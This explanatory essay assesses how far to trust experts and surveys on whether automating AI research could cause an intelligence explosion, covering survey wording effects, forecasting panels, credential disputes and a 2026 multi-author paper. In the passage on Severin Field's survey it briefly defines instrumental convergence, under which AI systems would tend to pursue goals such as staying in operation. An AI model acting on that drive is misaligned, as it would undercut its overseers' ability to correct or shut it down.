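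Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured companies adopting the machines, even though the question included an instruction to consider only what was feasible.

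A subtler change to the question also has a large effect. The survey asks half the respondents in which year an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asks the other half how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a clear opinion should give equivalent answers to both. In 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight, so 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

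The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 that attracted so much attention. The drop is still real, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in both years. Changes over time in a repeated survey are therefore more trustworthy than the forecast dates.

The most extreme example of a form's contents changing the answers comes from another study, which Grace and colleagues cite as a warning. College graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence, and their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the form included the odds of some unlikely events as examples. The effect on AI researchers is probably much smaller, because they are more used to numbers and have thought more about the subject. But AI Impacts varied the wording of its questions about dates and not of the argument about an intelligence explosion, so nobody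 knows how far the median would move if "could" became "would", or if the form also included the case for diminishing returns.

### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys largely the same people every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so a change in the forecasts is more likely to reflect people changing their minds than a change in who was surveyed. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The answers to many of the questions will be known within a few years.

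In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. The median year, assuming agreement happens, was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

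A person who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, which is half of the 80% chance that it ever happens. This result therefore doesn't mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. The experts gave 2065 as the year by which agreement was 75% likely, if it happens at all. Without that condition, the chance by 2065 is 60%, so it would pass 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

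These dates are later than those of AI Impacts, even though its respondents were judging a harder standard. They gave 2042 for machines that do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The definition alone therefore can't explain the gap. The panel's date also required a product on the market and recognition by a majority of its members, which may account for part of the gap. The rest probably comes from who answered and how the question was put, so the two surveys can't be treated as successive measurements of one opinion.

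The superforecasters again expected faster progress than the experts on a nearer milestone, when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The panel also rated AI on a scale of importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The top level is a "technology of the epoch", comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching that level by 2040, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5%. An intelligence explosion would presumably put AI at that level, but AI could also get there in other ways.

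Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate set of forecasts from August 2025 that comes closer to addressing the returns question. Experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. That would be a large acceleration, but it could come from companies buying chips faster, and it would not have to sustain itself.

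The published headlines of the 2026 survey combine computer scientists, economists and others into one group of "experts". This is sensible for comparing them with superforecasters, but it doesn't show whether economists are more doubtful than computer scientists about returns.

Many people, including the institute, misread the question behind the panel's best-known result. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would do years of research in days or weeks, outperform any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The institute then asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance, and Gizmodo reported in *Big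 Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* that rapid progress had "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

When a survey asks experts to predict what share of a panel will vote for each scenario, their answers don't reveal how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. On average, this expert expects 23% of the votes to go to the rapid scenario. A second expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both answer 23%, although the second has ruled out rapid progress.

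The institute asked people to predict a panel's later judgement because scenarios like these have no agreed test, and using the panel's judgement lets the organisers score and reward predictions. After critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the problem, the institute revised its report. Its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is harder to read but correct. The 2026 question on AGI avoids the ambiguity by asking for the probability of a definite event, that more than half the panel will agree.

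Critics also objected that the slow scenario was not slow. In it, AI handles about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots make coffee in some homes, and respondents who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, just as it covers anything faster than the rapid one. This is logically right, but people often take the middle of a range as normal, so calling this scenario slow may have led some of them to expect more. The rapid scenario likewise has no higher option, so respondents who expected an intelligence explosion by 2030 would choose the same answer as those who expected spectacular progress without one.

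### Polls quoted for more than they asked

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He disliked Bostrom's reliance on the 2012–13 survey, whose respondents included conference participants and Greek researchers, so he ran his own poll. He asked 193 researchers honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Eighty replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

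Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, one of the four people on Roko's list, replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that "more than 25 years" is not the same as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that a danger can deserve attention long before it is close. In his poll, Etzioni had asked the fellows only for a date, not whether they were worried.

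Dafoe and Russell were right that experts can expect a distant date and still be concerned, so Etzioni was wrong to use answers about timing to judge concern. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey supports them. Nearly anyone who shared the median views of the most-cited authors it surveyed would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form in 2016, yet those authors put the chance that HLMI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at 21% on average. Etzioni's poll does add something, since a quarter of the fellows said never. His sample was also better than the one he criticised, with a response rate of 41% and no link to a conference on AGI.

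A more recent AAAI survey is easy to misread in the same way. In March 2025, the association published a report on the future of AI research, together with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They could still believe that AGI is close but needs one more idea, which sceptics overlook when they cite the result, as they often do, as evidence that researchers don't expect AGI. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much a method can change before it stops being a current approach.

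Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 authors of AI papers by the publication Cybernews. About 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22% thought it already existed. About 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, but the poll's definition left room for different readings. It described a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. If helping to create a better version is enough, Claude's work at Anthropic already qualifies. If the second half of the definition also counts, Claude's work does not qualify by Anthropic's own index, which rated none of the company's research as done without people.

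Six respondents also said that superintelligence already exists. They either used the word very loosely or answered carelessly, and in a sample this small, either can noticeably shift a result. Chance alone could move the 26% figure by more than eight percentage points.

People who repeat risk figures from memory tend to lose details of the survey question. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that the median view among researchers in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The median in the 2024 survey was 10%, but the question covered both human extinction and a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which people might survive. The question also didn't mention an intelligence explosion, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers expect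 one.

People who build AI have not necessarily studied the arguments about where it leads. For the 2025 paper *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the most basic concepts in AI safety. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The experts least worried about catastrophe also tended to know least about such concepts.

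Field's result shows that people described as AI experts may not be familiar with a particular argument. It does not show that learning the concepts makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and someone who finds the subject implausible may never look into it. Nor does a gap in knowledge about safety prove a gap in knowledge about returns, which many researchers encounter in their daily work. AI Impacts dealt with the unfamiliarity by printing the argument for an intelligence explosion in the question, so that every respondent at least knew what it was. But respondents judged the claim quickly from a few lines of text, though economists have spent years trying to measure it.

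## Judging a particular expert or panel

Outsiders usually hear the claim that AI will cause an intelligence explosion from one speaker, or read it in a statement signed by famous people. The average opinion of thousands of researchers is little help in deciding whether to believe that speaker. Philosophers and sociologists have developed ways to assess an expert without having the same expertise.

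### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), described a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't follow the technical evidence. He listed five things the novice can still examine.

| Evidence | What to look for when the subject is an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and their replies to each other | Whether the speaker answers the strongest objections, such as diminishing returns |
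| Agreement from other experts | Whether they reached their views separately |
| Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and prizes | Which of the five questions the degree or prize concerns |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the speaker, and what the speaker would lose by changing sides |
| Past record | Whether earlier predictions on similar questions came true |

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. Experts have little track record on an intelligence explosion, so the other four sources of evidence matter more than usual.

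People often misread agreement. Suppose two experts endorse a claim:

odds after = odds before × L<sub>1</sub> × L<sub>2</sub>

L<sub>1</sub> is how many times likelier the first expert is to endorse the claim if it is true than if it is false. L<sub>2</sub> is the same ratio for the second expert, given that the first has already endorsed it. If ten experts judge separately and each ratio is 2, their endorsements multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1,024. If the other nine just trust the first, their ratios are 1, and the ten endorsements only double the odds.

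Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to transform the world more than any earlier technological revolution, and they trace this expectation to a single idea, that AI will speed up its own progress by automating AI research. If the same argument convinced all these researchers, a flaw in it would mislead them all. Sceptics who dismiss the idea because their colleagues do are not judging independently either. It helps to ask an expert which piece of evidence changed their mind, and then see how many others give the same answer.

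### Why everyone trespasses

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two levels of expertise in a field. People with contributory expertise can do research in it, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently. Collins, who had spent decades among physicists looking for gravitational waves, tested his own expertise. He and a physicist answered the same written questions, and nine specialists tried to tell which one was the physicist. Seven were unsure, and two picked Collins.

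Nobody does research on all five questions, so a person can have at best interactional expertise on several of them. David Thorstad's slip over the figures for research effort showed the limits of such expertise.

One test of this sort of expertise is to ask a speaker to state the opposing view in terms its supporters would accept. A commenter in *What is bunk?* used a version of this test, ignoring anyone who could not describe the mainstream position they rejected. Another reader asked for evidence that people who learn their opponents' language are more often right. The commenter answered only that people who don't learn it never convince a field of anything. So the test can show that a speaker knows the subject, but not that the speaker is right.

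*Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, examines experts who pass judgement on fields in which they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, which require combining evidence and skills from several fields. Whether AI will cause an intelligence explosion is one of these questions. Anyone who gives a probability for it has to make assumptions about both chips and returns to research, so a chip engineer or an economist has to rely on assumptions from outside their own field.

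Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has no relevant evidence. This might have worked for returns in 2010, when hardly anyone had tried to measure them for AI, but it doesn't now. Another is that the expert's own field settles the matter. An intelligence explosion requires a favourable answer to every question, so a specialist could in principle refute the claim that one will happen from within a single field, but nobody can establish it that way. An engineer who proved that electricity would run out when AI was just above the human level would not need to know anything about algorithms. Sceptics therefore have less need to trespass than believers do, but only if their evidence is conclusive, unlike Jeff Hawkins's remark that there are always limits.

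The remaining excuse is that the expert's skills transfer to the new field. Michael Guerzhoy used his training in computer science to find the gap in a proof by cognitive scientists, and anyone with the same training can check that he did. A speaker who claims a more general gift for clear thinking needs to support that claim with results in the new field. Ballantyne advises experts to be more modest and to work with people from the other fields, which a panel can do more easily than one speaker.

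### The dispute over credentials

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to spread the idea of an intelligence explosion, is self-taught and has no degree. Some critics have treated that as enough reason to dismiss his ideas. One reader of his website wrote to several people about his ideas and posted an anonymous reply that called him a high-school dropout who had never written a computer program. Other readers pointed to a program he had written, and the original poster added a warning that the reply might not be honest or well informed. Even if the reply had described his schooling accurately, it would not have identified a mistake in his argument.

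An outsider who can't judge a technical point can still learn something from how people take criticism. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, sent a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his criticism of Yudkowsky's institute, to its director, Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but had not yet been answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

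Yudkowsky expected a lot from his critics. In 2009 the AAAI, whose president was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel of researchers that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson asked why Yudkowsky did not take such eminent people's disagreement more seriously. Yudkowsky answered that he had no evidence that they had made more than a snap judgement. He said he would take notice if someone drew his feedback loop, drew a different one, and explained why the second fitted the historical evidence equally well. Another participant wondered what combination of AI, moral philosophy and cognitive psychology critics would need before their disagreement counted.

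That combination is a very demanding standard, and it was applied to the question of how moral judgements arise and how to build them into a machine. It would be the wrong standard for an intelligence explosion because it leaves out economics and engineering. Yudkowsky's own request for reasons was fairer. But Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had not asked the panel for their reasons, and had not made his own easy to find, because he had never put the main argument into a short paper for a standard journal. Both men were right. Expert disagreement without published reasons is weak evidence, and so is the lack of a rebuttal to an argument scattered over hundreds of blog posts.

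In a later online argument, one reader claimed that careful outsiders can judge technical questions. The reader noted that Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both have impeccable credentials but contradict each other about the danger of AI, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. The reader also noted that people can finish a doctorate in machine learning without ever thinking about human-level AI. As an example of a good outsider, the reader cited a blogger without medical training whom they considered weeks ahead of the health authorities on COVID-19. An opponent answered that disagreement among experts doesn't make non-experts right, and that checking a stranger's reasoning from scratch is much harder than checking a qualification. The opponent added that if nobody has relevant experience of future AI, Yudkowsky doesn't either.

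The COVID example is weaker than it looks because people remember the outsiders who were right. The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed, because the first reader agreed that anyone without the time or skill to work out what is true should defer to qualifications. How much an outsider can check depends on the question. Any patient reader can spot a circular argument, but estimating the returns to research takes data and statistical training.

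Journalists have often used job titles to decide who counts as an expert. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from around 2015, sceptics first said that only cranks on the internet worried about AI, and then, after Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates expressed concern, that no real AI researcher did. In response, the post lists prominent researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or a singularity, including Russell, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

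The list disproves the claim that no AI researcher was worried. But it includes only people chosen for what they had said, so it can't show what the field as a whole thought. Neither could the articles it criticised. The list also mixes several opinions, so an outsider would be wrong to count every name as a vote for an intelligence explosion. Hutter expected a speed explosion but "not necessarily" an intelligence explosion. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and then a period in which things would "get really crazy", but said he didn't know about a singularity.

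### What became of the four names

In 2010 Roko named David Chalmers, Joshua Tenenbaum, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig as people qualified to debunk the singularity. None of them has since debunked it or shown that it will happen.

Chalmers has contributed the most, because he made an argument that everyone else could criticize. He has since worked more on machine consciousness. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), he asked whether systems like today's chatbots have experiences, a question his argument about an intelligence explosion had deliberately set aside. His later fame for work on consciousness therefore adds no support to the claim that an explosion will happen.

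Russell became one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him comparing control of AI to containment in nuclear fusion research, which nobody treats as optional. He also reported that senior colleagues were privately worried but had never said so in public. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he treats an intelligence explosion as a real possibility but accepts that returns might diminish and the process gradually stop. His warning doesn't depend on an explosion happening, because he argues that machines more capable than people would be dangerous if they pursued the wrong goals, and people could build such machines slowly.

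Norvig has been more relaxed. In the 2020 edition of their textbook, he and Russell point out that every other technology has followed an S-curve, and that less than a century of high technology is too little history to extrapolate from. In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argued that the leading language models were already general in the sense that matters, despite their many faults. That is an opinion about what is possible, and someone who holds it can still think that AI will improve gradually.

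Tenenbaum has mostly studied how machines differ from people. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote with several others, found that the models had largely mastered the rules and patterns of language but used it much less reliably for tasks such as reasoning about the world. In the same year, he and Russell co-wrote, with others, a proposal for AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Neither work argues that an intelligence explosion will or won't happen.

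All four are therefore good sources on possibility, and Russell and Norvig are also good on parts of extension. None of the four has specialised in measuring returns, though the argument has moved towards that question since 2010.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Experts can disagree even when their expertise fits the question perfectly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, for example, have very similar expertise. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep neural networks, and LeCun had worked in Hinton's laboratory and later with Bengio at Bell Labs.

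*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a warning published in September 2026, lists Hinton and Bengio among its 22 authors. LeCun did not take part, according to a Romanian report by HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. His absence alone proves little, since people decline to sign papers for many reasons. But he has argued for years that language models lack an adequate understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, and that researchers need a different design for AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event.

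LeCun accepts that machines can eventually match people, but he disputes how far current methods can go and how suddenly progress could come. Better economic estimates of returns would not settle that disagreement, but new models might, by succeeding or failing at the tasks he says they can't do.

Prizes don't help much in judging an expert either. Hinton also has a Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks, which shows that he understands how they learn, but not that he knows whether the thousandth improvement to one will be harder to find than the tenth. Herbert Simon won a Nobel prize too, and his forecasts about AI were badly wrong.

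Experts on both sides can have interests at stake. LeCun worked for Meta until 2025 and then founded a company to pursue the kind of AI he favours, so he gains if investors lose faith in language models. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the risks. That removed one conflict of interest, though a reputation for warnings can also be hard to give up. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI and has more reason to exist if the danger is real. This doesn't show that any of them is insincere. A speaker's interests are a reason to examine the argument more closely, but an outsider who checks for them only on the side they already distrust will end up more biased than before.

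### A paper with 22 authors

Chan and colleagues brought together people from several fields, as Ballantyne recommends. Their author list gives employers, and the table lists the field of each person's main work.

| Field | Authors and employers | Questions they can inform |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Andrew Barto (University of Massachusetts Amherst), Yoshua Bengio (Mila, University of Montreal, LawZero), Jeff Clune (University of British Columbia, Vector Institute), Thore Graepel (University College London), Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto, Vector Institute), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Sheila McIlraith (University of Toronto, Vector Institute), Sören Mindermann (University of Cambridge), Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Dawn Song (University of California, Berkeley), Philip Torr (University of Oxford) | Possibility and extension; some of returns |
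| Economics and economic policy | Anton Korinek (University of Virginia, Anthropic), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Sam Manning (GovAI, Foundation for American Innovation) | Returns |
| AI policy and forecasting | Ben Bariach (University of Oxford), Alan Chan (GovAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Tom Davidson (Forethought), Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute), Girish Sastry (Guidelight) | Timing; returns, for Davidson and Eth |
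| Philosophy | Hilary Greaves (University of Oxford) | The soundness of the argument |
| Law | Christoph Winter (University of Cambridge, Institute for Law & AI) | None of the five, but the proposals for government |

Half of the authors are AI researchers, and none of the group designs chips or power systems for a living, so the group is weakest on those inputs. The paper concentrates on better software for existing hardware, which removes much of the need to assess them.

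The paper also defines an intelligence explosion more loosely than Good did, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This could happen without producing a superintelligence. The 22 signatories claim only that such an acceleration could happen, so their signatures don't count as predictions that it will.

Chan and colleagues are in a good position to describe how AI companies now do research, because Pachocki and Clark work at two of the leading ones. The best numbers still come from the companies. The group describes Anthropic's figure of 26% as the share of work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level supervision. On Anthropic's own scale, AI at that level completes most of a task, which is a slightly weaker claim. The group is frank about failures, and mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 can't do some debugging tasks that experienced researchers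 finish in hours or days. One success it cites is an automated system that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop. Clune helped build that system, so he knows it well but isn't a neutral judge of its importance.

The group relies on a few specialists to assess returns. Korinek and Davidson have modelled the feedback between AI and research, and Eth has written about it with Davidson. The main estimate comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who are outside the group. They put r, the measure of returns that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Ho had helped produce the earlier estimates for chess and other software, and Whitfill is one of Cunningham's co-authors. Ho and Cunningham also commented on a draft of the 22-author paper. These are the right people to consult, but they belong to one small research community,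 so agreement among several of their papers is not independent confirmation.

If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, Chan and colleagues calculate, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report, put the five weeks in its headline but not the conditions. The figure is also sensitive to the assumptions. In the economists' simplest model, with λ equal to 1 and software efficiency tripling each year at the start, the time in years for the pace to rise tenfold is

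0.9 ÷ [(1 − 1/r) × ln 3]

This gives about 1.7 years if r is 1.9, but almost five years if r is 1.2. Reaching a tenfold pace in a year and a half therefore requires a faster start or a different model.

The paper also argues from intuition that progress would slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers. But the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, who have the same training as half of the paper's authors, rated researchers' effort as less important to past progress than cheaper computing. They therefore seem less sure that labour matters so much.

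Chan and colleagues are more cautious about the other obstacles. They call the evidence on computing mixed and accept that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training, which can take three months or more, would delay progress. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary for policymakers, leaves out the mixed evidence on computing and says the feedback could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Readers who see only the summary will think the group is surer than it is.

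The group extrapolates from current trends to estimate that AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028, and it calls this extrapolation tentative. Nobody is in the group because of a record in forecasting tournaments, so the date deserves no more weight than the trends behind it.

Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Four of them (Pachocki, Horvitz, Clark and Korinek) list an AI company as an employer. Stan adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Song is also Meta's vice president of AI research, which the author list omits. Company staff may gain if investors believe that their employer's products will soon improve themselves. But the paper calls for outside auditors and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could cost those employers money. Several other authors work for organisations that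 study AI risk, which attract more funding and attention when people take the risk seriously.

The paper's most credible request is that companies report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI that does research, because nobody can estimate returns properly without those figures. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish them without waiting for a law.

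Horvitz led the AAAI when its 2009 panel reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion. According to 董, Hinton wrote on 3 October 2026 that the idea is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Experts who change their minds after new evidence deserve more attention than those who never do. But if they all changed their minds because of the same company figures, an outsider should examine those figures.

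The United Nations chose experts differently for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its rules require a balance of disciplines and regions and allow no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. Members include Balaraman Ravindran, who works on reinforcement learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Three of the paper's authors are at Oxford and three are at the Vector Institute, which would have broken the affiliation rule, and all the authors' universities and companies are in North America or Britain.

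The UN's rules make it harder for one company, country or circle of colleagues to dominate, so the panel is a better guide to how AI affects the world. But its task is to summarise research on AI's benefits and risks in general, and the UN didn't choose its members for their knowledge of self-improvement. A balance of regions and disciplines doesn't guarantee that any member has measured returns to AI research. Korinek and Davidson are better sources on that question than a majority of either group.
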